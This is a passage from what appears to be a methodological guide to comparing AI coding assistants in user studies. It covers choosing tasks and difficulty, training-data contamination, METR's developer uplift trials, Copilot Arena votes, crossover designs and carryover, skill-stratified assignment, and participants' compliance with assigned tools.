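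Real rankings also depend on the kind of task. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models by which of two code suggestions programmers accepted during their own work. For 14 of the 45 pairs of models, the win rate differed by more than 16.6 percentage points between algorithm design and ordinary front-end or back-end code. Only three pairs differed that much between Python and all other programming languages. Some of these differences will be due to chance, since algorithm design made up 18% of the data, which works out at fewer than 50 votes per pair. Even so, researchers with room for only a few tasks would probably do better to vary the kind of work than the programming language.

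### A procedure for selecting tasks

Suppose a company wants to know which of two assistants would serve its developers better and has time for eight tasks. Its researchers could proceed as follows.

1. **List the kinds of work the claim covers.** They classify the last 200 tickets the developers closed and find 90 bug fixes, 60 new features, 30 sets of tests and 20 reorganisations of existing code.
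2. **Sample across them.** In proportion, eight tasks would include 3.6 bug fixes, 2.4 features, 1.2 sets of tests and 0.8 reorganisations, which round to 4, 2, 1 and 1. Within each kind they draw tickets at random, since choosing by hand would favour tickets that make neat exercises.
3. **Write parallel versions.** Participants who use both tools need a different task for each, so the researchers write a second task of equal difficulty for each of the eight.
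4. **Pilot with every tool.** People from outside the main study try the tasks with both assistants. This catches unclear instructions and tests that reject correct solutions, as well as tasks that work in only one of the tools.
5. **Set the time limit.** The researchers choose it from the pilot times with the slower tool, so that most people can finish with either.
6. **Publish the dropped tasks.** They list each task they removed, with the reason and the pilot results for both tools.

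Writing parallel versions is often the slowest of these steps. Shihab and colleagues needed two matching tasks for ten students, who worked once without Copilot and once with it. They first tried a search bar and a sorting function, but a pilot with 13 people showed that these differed too much in complexity and scope. In one replacement task, students added a field for entering a distance, with a switch between units. In the other, they added a way to choose a profile picture. Both tasks had the same three stages: build the visible element, make it respond to the user and save the data. In both tasks, the first two stages had four tests each and the last had five. The researchers then compared correct solutions to the two tasks and found similar numbers of lines, statements, variables and control structures (the parts of a program that repeat steps or choose between them).

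Matching solutions on size helps, but they may still differ in difficulty for a person with an assistant. Two solutions of 60 lines may be equally hard to write by hand, but an assistant may produce one of them at the first attempt if it resembles a common tutorial. Pilot times also help, but a small pilot gives imprecise estimates. If six people try each version and times typically vary by 12 minutes from person to person, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 12 × √(2/6), or about 7 minutes. With a pilot of that size, researchers would notice if one version took twice as long as the other, but not if it took five minutes longer. They still need to vary which version goes with which tool.

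The time limit can also determine which tool looks better. Suppose 50% of tool A's users finish within 20 minutes and 60% within 40, while 30% of tool B's users finish within 20 minutes and 90% within 40. Tool A would look better in a study with a 20-minute limit, but tool B would look better if the limit were 40 minutes.

Dropping tasks can bias a comparison if they are dropped because one tool failed on them. Suppose researchers pilot 12 tasks and remove four on which tool A kept crashing. On the remaining eight, people solve six with tool A and five with tool B. On the four dropped tasks, they had solved none with A and three with B, so B leads eight to six over all 12 tasks. A faulty test is a good reason to drop a task, but poor results with one tool are not. It is safest to write down the acceptable reasons before the pilot starts.

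### The difficulty window

A task can distinguish two tools only if it is too hard for the assistant to finish from the instructions alone, but easy enough that some participants finish it with at least one of the tools. Chen and colleagues' tasks were in this range, since participants solved some but not all of them with each tool.

A task that once fell within that range can soon become too easy. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR, where they work, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. If a model had a horizon of 27 hours, for example, that would be 54 times as long as a typical half-hour laboratory task.

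A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, so estimating its success rate on shorter tasks requires a second assumption, for instance that each halving of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by 1.8. Going from 27 hours to half an hour takes almost six halvings, which raises the odds from even to about 29 to 1, a success rate of 97%. The model would achieve this without a participant's help. In an experiment with two such models, nearly all participants would succeed with both, and any difference in time would mostly reflect how fast the models run.

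Measured horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as the typical spread between people. At the low end, a 27-hour horizon would fall to about 12 hours, and the success rate on a half-hour task would still be about 94% under the same assumption.

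A more important caveat is that the tasks behind METR's horizon figures are much "cleaner" than real work, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It adds that agents do worse when tasks are messier and when scoring is holistic rather than automatic. An agent with a 27-hour horizon should therefore not be expected to manage projects of that length in a company. But tasks in laboratory studies are usually clean and automatically scored too, so study designers have less reason to expect agents to fall short of their measured horizons.

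Researchers can check how hard a task is for each tool by giving the tool the task's text ten times without human help. If an agent solves it every time, the task needs to be harder. Researchers can make it longer, but they can also require more judgement or set a higher standard. Newsroom America (2026) reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of benchmark results, met the standard the group sets for its employees.

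Bug fixes become harder when a colleague has to accept them. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of recent agents' fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of real bugs. A laboratory task with the same standard would leave participants something to do after the agent stops. But somebody would have to judge the solutions, which is less convenient than checking them against known answers. An alternative is a task with no fixed endpoint, such as making a program run as fast as possible. Researchers can still score it automatically, and even a strong agent leaves room for improvement.

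### Tasks the model has seen before

Language models learn from public text and code, which may include a study's tasks or their solutions. Researchers call this contamination. A model that has seen the solution may reproduce it from memory, so its success is weak evidence of how it would handle new work. The paper on METR's 2025 trial raises this concern about the HTTP server task in the 2022 Copilot experiment, since such a program probably resembles a large amount of training data.

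In a trial against no AI, contamination (training on a task's solution) makes the assistant look too good. When a study compares two assistants, contamination makes them look more alike than they are if both models were trained on the solution. If only one was, that assistant gains an advantage that would disappear in a company's private code. Training on many problems of the same type can have a similar effect, even if the model doesn't copy a solution. Chi and colleagues found that smaller models tended to rank higher on benchmarks of short programming problems than in programmers' own work, and suggested that these models had been trained on too many competition-style exercises.

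The best protection against memorized solutions is to use code that no model can have seen, such as a private project or one written for the study. If researchers use public code, the task should be newer than the training data of both models. They can also test for memorization by asking each model for the solution without showing it the project, since a close match would be hard to explain otherwise. Another test is to change the requirements slightly without making them harder. If a model solves the original nine times in ten but the changed version only three times in ten, it was probably relying on memory.

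Even if a bug fix is not in the training data, an agent with web access can look up how the maintainers of a public project fixed the bug. Blocking the web for both tools prevents this but also removes a feature that customers would have, so private code is the better solution when comparing whole products. Publishing the tasks afterwards creates the same problem for the next study, so anyone repeating the experiment with newer models should write new parallel versions.

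### Task text as a ready-made prompt

A good fixed task specifies exactly what to build, so its text also makes a good prompt. Shihab and colleagues cite earlier research in which students often asked Copilot for an entire solution at once, then used their remaining prompts to repair it. With a capable agent, there may be nothing to repair. Participants then paste in the task text and wait, and the experiment measures how well the model follows the researchers' instructions.

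One remedy is to withhold the task description from the model, as Mozannar and colleagues did. Other researchers could show participants a short video of the finished feature, or report a fault as a customer would ("some invoices show the wrong total") without naming the cause. Presenting the task text as an image no longer helps much, because current assistants can read screenshots.

Each of these methods makes the work slightly less uniform, because participants may interpret a video or a complaint differently. Forbidding pasting may also be unrealistic, since developers can paste real tickets into their assistants. In METR's 2025 trial, the developers' own tasks ranged from brief descriptions of a problem to detailed analyses. For a comparison of whole products, a sensible compromise is to allow pasting but write the task like a real ticket, including the usual gaps. Researchers can then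 give the same answers to anyone who asks about the gaps, and a tool that prompts its user to ask will benefit.

### Letting developers bring their own tasks

METR's two trials are the most informative example of the alternative. Both compared working with AI to working without it, so they do not rank tools, but the difficulties they encountered would also affect a comparison of two assistants.

In the 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers listed real issues from projects they regularly worked on, such as bug reports and feature requests. They split any issue that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI on that issue. The order matters because a developer who already knew she could use AI might define a larger task or divide one job into three. When allowed to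 use AI, the developers could choose any tool, and mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their own working times.

The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The issues actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The models are old now, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to time tasks rather than rely on users' impressions.

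METR (2026) reported on a larger follow-up study that began in August 2025. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. In the results below, a negative figure means that tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Work done | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
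| Ten of them, returning | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero, so the data alone do not establish a speed-up. METR thinks developers probably work faster with AI now than they did in early 2025, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much, mainly because participants had stopped bringing a fair sample of their work. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One wrote that they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

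An invented example shows how much this can distort a result. A developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three, an average of 18.5%. If she leaves those three out of the experiment, the researchers will measure a saving of 5%, even if they time her accurately.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others produced work of different quality with and without AI, or had trouble reporting their time because they did other things while an agent ran. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect for these developers.

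In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate the bias from the published data. TFD estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The estimate rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the data. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect and does not present 20% as a best guess. The exercise makes METR's explanation plausible, but a reanalysis cannot recover the unrecorded tasks.

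Developers would probably withhold fewer tasks from a comparison of two assistants, since nobody would have to work without AI. But a developer who relies on an agent might still withhold a large code reorganisation for fear of having to do it with a chat assistant. Fixed tasks prevent this kind of selection, although people can still refuse to take part.

### What METR has tried since

METR listed fixed-task experiments among six ways to continue its research. The others were shorter and more intensive experiments, data from ordinary work, questionnaires, automated tests of agents, and assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it.

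METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR treats as a soft upper bound. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they knew how wrong such impressions had been before.

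Another problem with estimates from ordinary work is that engineers without AI would have built less or built something different, as Epoch AI cautions about a similar analysis of its own. Fixed tasks avoid this problem because everyone builds the same thing. For the same reason, they don't capture the benefit of an assistant that encourages people to attempt more ambitious work.

In November 2026 METR returned to a fixed task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, two Anthropic models. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tuned a model, or trained an existing model further. Participants with Fable 5 took roughly 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

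The design avoids several of the problems above. All participants had AI, and none could withhold a task. A faster script is always possible, so even the strong models left room for improvement. But there was only one task, and optimising a script gives quick, exact feedback that much programming lacks. The 1.8 is therefore an estimate for this task, and the gap might be much smaller for other work.

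There is a hint that it does. An export-control order cut developers off from Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks in June 2026, and most of those using it in Claude Code went back to Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written summary of a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, reports that the share of the developers' work that was merged barely changed. The two results are compatible, because Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 and merging depends on reviewers as well as coding speed. Developers may also have spent much of their time on tasks for which either model was good enough.

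### Copilot Arena: comparing models in real work

Chi and colleagues used Copilot Arena, a free extension for the code editor VS Code, to compare models in people's own work without asking anyone to submit tasks. As a programmer typed, the extension displayed two completions from different models, one above the other. The programmer could accept the upper one with tab or the lower one with shift and tab, or ignore both. Accepting a completion counted as a vote for the model that produced it.

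The extension put the two suggestions in random order, in case people favoured the upper one, and waited until both were ready so that the faster model gained no advantage. Over three months, the researchers collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users. Users could not keep difficult work away from a model they disliked, because each pair of suggestions came from a new draw of models.

To turn votes into a ranking, the researchers gave each model a strength β and estimated the values that best fitted the votes. In this method, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that model i beats model j is

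e^βᵢ ÷ (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

Two equally strong models each win half their contests. If one is stronger by 0.4, it wins about 60% of them. Because the method combines all the pairings, it can rank two models that were rarely compared directly.

The resulting order barely correlated with the order on three automated programming benchmarks (rank correlations of 0.10, −0.10 and −0.15). Its correlation with the programming section of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers in a chat window, was 0.62. Each comparison included ten models or fewer, so these figures are imprecise, but they give no support for choosing a completion model by its benchmark rank.

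The votes also have limits. Users typically voted seven seconds after the suggestions appeared, which is long enough to judge whether code looks right but not whether it will cause problems later. They voted on well under 1% of the 4.5 million suggestions, and less often when suggestions came slowly. The researchers could not include GitHub Copilot, because its model was not available to outside software. Most importantly, a vote concerns a few lines of code, while a session with a modern agent may change dozens of files. Comparing two complete agent sessions side by side would take a user far more time, and she could keep only one result.

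Researchers can still combine real work with fixed tasks. They can use records of what developers do, from tickets or a tool like Copilot Arena, to choose the mix of fixed tasks, and then compare the assistants fairly on those tasks. If the same developers also use each assistant on their own work for a few weeks, the researchers can check whether the ranking holds outside the laboratory. If it does not, the fixed tasks probably left out something that matters in that work, such as knowledge of the codebase or unclear requirements.

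## Assigning people to tools and allowing for skill

After choosing the tasks, researchers have to decide who does which task with which tool. Programmers differ widely in ability, and most already have a favourite assistant. If the stronger programmers mostly use one tool, or if most people already know one of the tools, the result will reflect skill or familiarity as well as the tools themselves.

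### One tool per person or both

In a between-subjects design, each participant uses only one tool, and researchers compare the groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant uses every tool, on different tasks, so researchers can compare each person's results across tools. If participants also use the tools in different orders, it is a crossover design.

Suppose a fast programmer needs 20 minutes with tool A and 25 with tool B, while a slow one needs 60 and 65. If both use both tools, each finishes 5 minutes faster with A. If the fast programmer uses only B and the slow one only A, A looks 35 minutes slower. Large groups even out such differences in skill, but a within-subjects design, in which everyone uses both tools, usually needs fewer people.

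How much it helps to compare people with themselves depends on how consistent their scores are. *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments* (Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues, 2021) examined 35 software engineering experiments and found a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.3 between a person's two scores, whereas it cites 0.7 as typical of studies that test people twice. Comparing people with themselves still gave more precise results than comparing the same number of people in separate groups, but the gain was smaller than most researchers would expect.

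A within-subjects design suits tools that people learn quickly and use similarly, such as two versions of one interface. It also lets participants say which tool they prefer. Kitchenham and colleagues consider crossover experiments much less risky for comparing working conditions, such as background noise, than for comparing competing techniques. Switching from a chat assistant to an agent is closer to a change of technique.

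A between-subjects design, in which each person uses only one tool, is better when the first session would spoil the second. For example, Balepur and colleagues gave students unannounced questions about their own code. If each student had used both tools, they would have expected the questions in the second session. This design is also more practical when each session lasts a whole day or when researchers have only one good task.

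### Orders for two tools and for three

Counterbalancing means varying the order of the tools and the pairing of tools with tasks so that neither favours one tool. Two tools and two tasks give four possible sequences, which *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Vegas, Apa and Juristo, 2016) sets out as follows.

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool A, task 1 | Tool B, task 2 |
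| 2 | Tool B, task 1 | Tool A, task 2 |
| 3 | Tool A, task 2 | Tool B, task 1 |
| 4 | Tool B, task 2 | Tool A, task 1 |

Researchers with few participants sometimes use only two of these groups. Groups 1 and 2 are fair to both tools, because each tool appears once in each session and once with each task. But task 1 always comes first, so if people do better in the second session, researchers can't tell whether they improved with practice or task 2 was easier. With groups 1 and 3, by contrast, everyone uses tool A first. With groups 1 and 4, everyone does task 1 with tool A, so tool A would look better if task 1 were easier.

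Three tools can be used in six orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. If equal numbers of people follow each order, every tool comes first, second and third equally often, and directly follows each of the others equally often. If everyone does tasks 1, 2 and 3 in that sequence, each tool is also used for each task equally often. The number of participants should be a multiple of six, such as 18 or 24 rather than 20. Four tools have 24 possible orders, and few people can do four demanding tasks in a row without tiring.

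### What counterbalancing cannot fix

Counterbalancing works when practice or tiredness affects both tools equally, but it fails when using one tool first changes the next session more than using the other first. Methodologists call the lasting effect of an earlier treatment carryover.

In this invented example, people need 40 minutes for a task with either tool. People who start with tool A learn something that saves them 10 minutes on the next task, for instance because the tool explains its changes well, while starting with tool B saves only 2 minutes.

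| Order | Minutes with A | Minutes with B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 40 | 30 |
| B, then A | 38 | 40 |
| Average | 39 | 35 |

Even in a perfectly counterbalanced study, what people learn from the first tool can bias the comparison. If using tool A first saves *a* minutes on the later task with B, and using B first saves *b* minutes on the later task with A, the comparison favours B by (*a* − *b*)/2 minutes. For example, if *a* is 8 minutes more than *b*, B appears 4 minutes faster even when the tools are equally fast. The error disappears only when *a* and *b* are equal, and recruiting more people doesn't shrink it.

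This may have happened in a study by Chen and colleagues, which gave each student two tasks of the same type, one with Copilot and one with the agent OpenHands. The agent's advantage in correct solutions was similar whichever tool came first, but its advantage in user effort differed. The researchers suggest that students who started with the agent saw how to approach the problem, even if the agent failed, and then used that knowledge with Copilot. If so, the overall averages may understate how much effort the agent saved. However, the effort figures cover only correct solutions, and only five of the 20 students produced one with Copilot, so the difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance.

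#### Remedies for carryover

Researchers can limit the comparison to each person's first session, which no earlier tool has influenced. In the invented example, this correctly gives 40 minutes for each tool. However, it discards half the data, and researchers can no longer compare how the same person does with each tool.

Researchers have traditionally tested for carryover and discarded the second session only if they found it. Vegas and colleagues explain that this is unreliable, citing an analysis of 324 crossover trials that used a 10% threshold. About 32 trials should test positive at that threshold by chance alone. The analysis found 37 on one outcome and 34 on another, so most or all of the positive results may have been false alarms. The test can also miss real carryover in a small study. Vegas and colleagues advise using all the data even after a positive test, because first-session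 results can mislead when participants are few or vary widely. A reasonable compromise is to decide in advance to report both the full analysis and the first-session comparison.

Breaks between sessions are another remedy. In medicine, a long enough break lets a drug leave the body, but such a break is not always possible. *CrossCarry* (2023), which presents software for analysing crossover data, describes a blood pressure trial whose researchers could not interrupt treatment for ethical reasons. In a programming study, a short break helps with tiredness, but participants won't forget a technique they have just learned. Setting the second task in an unrelated codebase prevents participants from reusing what they learned about the code, though they may still reuse a way of working.

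Researchers can also add groups that use the same tool twice. In the example, people would finish the second task in 30 minutes if they began with A and 38 minutes if they began with B, whichever tool they used second, so the researchers would see that the earlier tool made the difference. *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025) shows why the usual design, in which everyone switches tools, cannot reveal this. With two sessions, using A instead of B can have three effects: one in the first session, one in the second session after A, and one in the second session after B. In the usual design, nobody uses A after A or B after B, so researchers can directly observe only the first-session effect.

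If researchers expect strong carryover, a between-subjects design is the safest choice, provided they can recruit enough people.

#### How often researchers deal with carryover

Vegas and colleagues surveyed software engineering experiments published from 2012 to 2014 in leading journals and conferences. More than half used crossover designs, but none of the 38 crossover papers they assessed dealt properly with carryover in either the design or the analysis.

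In their review *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) checked whether the advice had helped. They examined 67 experiments from papers that cited the earlier guidelines. Only two included carryover in their statistical model, and only three had a break meant to let the first treatment wear off. The two breaks with a stated length lasted 30 minutes and a day. Practice is probably worse in papers that don't cite the guidelines.

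Both teams recommend a linear mixed model, which estimates the effects of the tool, the session and the order together while allowing for each person's general level. This is better than simply comparing averages, but it does not solve the problem in the example. Vegas and colleagues acknowledge that no model can separate carryover from other differences between the two orders when the study uses only AB and BA.

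### Three kinds of skill

"Experienced developer" can mean at least three things. A person may be good at programming in general, know the particular language or codebase, or know how to get good results from a particular assistant. Someone with 15 years of Java experience might be new to Python and use Copilot every day.

General programming ability helps with either tool, so it is mainly a problem if chance puts more of the strong programmers in one group. Knowledge of the codebase can change the size of the difference between the tools. Skill with one assistant favours that assistant, and random assignment doesn't remove the advantage if nearly everyone in the study has that skill.

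Researchers have several ways of measuring skill, each with an obvious weakness.

| Measure | What it can capture | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | Programming, a language or a tool | Ten years may mean ten years of similar work |
| Self-rating | Any of the three skills | People use different standards |
| Pretest | Knowledge of a language or concept | Answering questions differs from building software |
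| Warm-up task | Performance on work like the study's | A single task gives an unreliable score |

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on which background measures predict success. In the study, 44 professional freelancers each did one Java task with Copilot and another without AI. The harder task was to let a desktop program read a user's Gmail inbox through Google's authorisation system. Of the 22 people who did this task with Copilot, 20 produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 who did it without AI.

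After allowing for whether participants used Copilot on the task, programming experience (p = 0.041) and earlier experience with the particular programming interface (p = 0.046) both predicted success. These results are only suggestive, because they barely passed the usual 5% threshold. Self-rated familiarity with the security protocol and frequency of Copilot use did not significantly predict success. The result for frequency of Copilot use is even weaker evidence that skill with the tool doesn't matter, because half the participants did this task without Copilot and so could not benefit from knowing it.

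Self-ratings do little to separate strong programmers from average ones when most people give the same answer. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 95% of participants rated their Python as intermediate to advanced. People also misjudge their own work. The simpler task in the study by Mousavi and colleagues was to make a secure network connection. None of the solutions was fully secure, but only four of the 44 freelancers said theirs was insecure.

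A warm-up task measures skill without asking participants to rate themselves, but the low correlations that Kitchenham and colleagues found suggest that a score on one task poorly predicts the score on the next. A correlation of 0.25 means that one score accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. If four warm-up tasks all correlated at 0.25 with one another and with the main task, their average score would correlate with the main task score at about 0.38 and account for about 14% of its variation. Several short exercises are therefore better than one long one. Participants should do them before the researchers assign the tools and without using either tool, or the scores will partly measure how well the tool they used suits them.

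For most studies, it makes sense to give participants a short pretest and ask about their years with the language, their earlier use of the codebase or library, and how often they use each assistant. This takes little time and lets researchers check whether the groups were alike.

### Stratified random assignment

Even with random assignment, small groups can differ by chance. Suppose 12 of 24 participants do well on the pretest, and the researchers randomly assign 12 people to each tool. There is a 22% chance that one group gets at least eight of the 12 strong programmers. If strong programmers are 20 minutes faster, an 8–4 split alone makes one group almost 7 minutes faster on average.

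Stratified random assignment prevents this. Researchers first divide people by skill and then draw lots separately within each level:

1. They give everyone the pretest and split them into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half.
2. Within each half, they randomly give six people tool A and six people tool B.
3. They include the pretest score in the analysis, which also adjusts for differences within each half.

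In a within-subjects study, researchers randomly assign people to the four sequences instead. Since people often sign up one at a time, researchers can work in blocks of four, randomly assigning the next four people at a skill level so that one goes to each sequence. Mousavi and colleagues used blocks of four for the whole sample, without splitting it by skill. This kept the four groups equal in size and spread each one across the nearly three months of recruitment, which also limits the harm from a silent update.

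Dividing people by too many characteristics makes the blocks hard to fill. Two levels of each of the three skills make eight combinations, and filling one block of four for each would require 32 people, split evenly among the combinations. It is usually better to stratify by the one or two measures most likely to predict success and adjust for the others in the analysis.

### Groups formed by experience

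In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) assigned 76 developers, most of them recruited from university courses, to conditions based on their experience, rather than sorting them by experience and then assigning them at random. People who had never or rarely used AI for programming worked without it, and the others could use any assistants they liked. The researchers then used task-related knowledge to decide whether each person got a Python or a Java task.

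Participants labelled recordings of their own sessions with what they were doing and how they felt. Those with AI reported more stable emotions than those without it. The study was meant to describe how two kinds of developers work in their normal conditions, and the result is useful for that purpose. It does not show that AI made anyone's emotions more stable, because people who had taken up AI may already have been more confident or more skilled. The researchers acknowledge both selection bias and differences in aptitude.

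The study has no habitual AI users working without AI and no non-users working with it, so the data cannot show how either group would have behaved in the other condition. Statistical adjustment cannot fix this. A tool comparison would have the same flaw if Cursor users got Cursor and Copilot users got Copilot. It could describe the two groups of users, but an employer could not use it to predict what would happen if the company changed tools.

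### Familiarity with one of the tools

Familiarity is the hardest kind of skill to allow for, because people cannot forget a tool they use every day. Chen and colleagues had this problem because their students all knew Copilot and were new to agents. The researchers chose these students because they believed most developers in spring 2025 were in the same position. They recruited through university mailing lists, and most participants had three to five years of what they call professional programming experience.

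Participants received written instructions, with no live training. They used Copilot in their own editor and OpenHands through a web page that the researchers had set up, with 40 minutes for each. The tasks came in three types, with two tasks of each type:

- collecting data from the web and analysing it, for example on house sales in a Hawaiian town
- fixing a bug in an established Python library
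- adding a feature to the plotting library Matplotlib, such as a switch to dark mode

The researchers chose data and bug-fixing tasks from problems that OpenHands had failed to solve alone, then extended the data tasks. Participants still solved significantly more tasks with OpenHands than with Copilot (p = 0.02), and nobody completed a data task with Copilot. Participants said OpenHands let them do things they couldn't do before and required less mental effort. But 55% understood Copilot's output better, and the group had a statistically significant preference for keeping Copilot (p = 0.04).

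These results estimate what happens when regular Copilot users first try an agent. They are useful to a company about to make the same change, but they do not show how the tools compare after three months. Success with the agent might rise as people learn to give it better instructions. Their preference for Copilot might fade, or it might persist because they still find the agent's changes hard to follow.

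One solution is to recruit people who are new to both tools, but they are increasingly rare and may not resemble the intended users. Kerr, Parasrampuria and colleagues favoured applicants with little Copilot experience for the 2025 sessions reported in *Cognitive Inclusivity in AI Coding Assistants* (2026), but only two of their 20 students had never used an AI coding assistant.

Another solution is to recruit equal numbers of regular users of each tool and have everyone use both. Suppose regular users of A need 30 minutes with A and 36 with B, while regular users of B need 38 with A and 28 with B. The groups are 6 and 10 minutes faster with their own tools, so the average advantage of using a familiar tool is 8 minutes. Across both groups, B is 2 minutes faster, averaging 32 minutes to A's 34. Treating the 8 minutes as the effect of practice assumes that people did not choose their tool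 because it suited the way they think. If they did, training other people will not produce the same benefit.

### Equal time or equal proficiency

Training can narrow a gap in familiarity, but researchers have to choose between giving everyone the same number of hours with each tool and training people until they are proficient with both.

Suppose that after an hour's training people take 34 minutes per task with chat assistant A and 38 with agent B. After one more hour of practice with A they reach their best time, 32 minutes, while with B they need ten more hours to reach theirs, 26 minutes. A study that gave people an hour's training with each tool would favour A, but one that trained them to proficiency would favour B. The nine extra hours of practice with B would be made up after 90 tasks, at 6 minutes saved per task. Researchers who train people to proficiency should therefore report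 the training time as a separate result.

Participants can be considered equally proficient once they have stopped improving with each tool. Requiring equal speed would remove the difference the study is meant to measure. Kitchenham and colleagues recommend following participants over several practice sessions and starting the formal comparison only when the correlations between their results begin to stabilise. They suspect, but do not claim to have shown, that too little training may be one reason people's scores in past experiments were so inconsistent. A checklist can cover the basics, such as giving the tool the right files, stopping it and undoing its changes.

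Short studies rarely give participants nearly this much practice. Mousavi and colleagues had participants review a brief tutorial. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 professional developers use Cursor's agent, which only three said they had used before. Each session was scheduled to last an hour, including a live demonstration at the start. An hour is enough to find out where newcomers struggle, but researchers who want to predict long-term productivity need to allow days or weeks of practice or recruit participants who already know both tools. Participants also need extra practice when a tool requires a new editor, as Cursor did for many of Adevinta's engineers.

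### Students or professionals

Students are easier to recruit than professionals, and they were the most common participants in the experiments that Frattini and colleagues reviewed. Using them is reasonable if the claim concerns people early in their careers, or if researchers have good reason to think that both groups would rank the tools the same way. A difference in overall speed, such as professionals finishing 20 minutes faster with both tools, matters much less than a difference in ranking, such as professionals doing better with the agent and students with the chat assistant.

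Skill may affect how much people benefit from a tool. In Chen and colleagues' study, more experienced participants seemed to gain more from the agent, although the groups were very small. Kitchenham and colleagues mention five earlier studies of other software engineering methods in which the new method helped skilled people more and may have hindered the less skilled. If so, a study that uses students could understate the benefit of a tool that takes skill to use, or even reverse the ranking of the tools.

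Even professional participants may not represent the developers a study is meant to inform. Mousavi and colleagues received 207 applications through a freelancing site, invited 143 people and analysed data from 44. Freelancers who bid for a two-hour study may differ from a company's permanent staff. Kumar and colleagues observed Microsoft developers working on projects they had contributed to before, so these participants had codebase knowledge that outsiders lack. If a study is meant to guide one employer, a sample of its own developers is better than a larger sample of students or freelancers.

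### Making sure people use the assigned tool

People assigned a tool may not use it. In pilot sessions for the Cursor study, some people began editing by hand and never returned to the agent. Kumar and colleagues then told participants to try to use the AI for all their tasks and to make only small changes themselves. This was sensible for a study of how people work with an agent, but in a comparison of products the same instruction could hide an important weakness, because customers can abandon a tool that gets in their way.

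Kerr and colleagues told everyone in their main study to use Copilot however they preferred, because their pilot participant had been unsure how much use was "allowed". For a comparison of products as sold, it is usually best to give the same instruction for both tools and record how much people use them. If researchers require use, they should require it equally for both tools and limit their claim to people who keep using the tool.

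People may also use a tool they are supposed to avoid. Mousavi and colleagues provided separate editors with Copilot switched on or off and recorded the screens, but say they could not guarantee compliance. They excluded five of the 49 people who finished, for reasons such as suspected AI use in the task without AI. A screen recording does not show a phone beside the keyboard, so Wu and colleagues had researchers present at every session. They still excluded one person who used AI against the rules.

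In a tool comparison, participants who cheat are likely to do so by going back to a favourite assistant when the assigned one fails. A permitted tool can also blur the comparison if it shares features with the tool it is being compared to. The Copilot version that Chen and colleagues tested already had an agent mode. They report that people using Copilot always ran their code themselves, which suggests that few relied on that mode. Still, researchers comparing chat with an agent should check the recordings for agent use in the chat condition.

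Removing rule-breakers from the data does not fully solve the problem. Suppose 20 people get tool B, and eight of them would succeed with it. Four of the other 12 get stuck, secretly switch to their usual assistant and succeed.

| Analysis | Successes with tool B | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the rules | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Keep the four who switched | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Exclude the four who switched | 8 of 16 | 50% |

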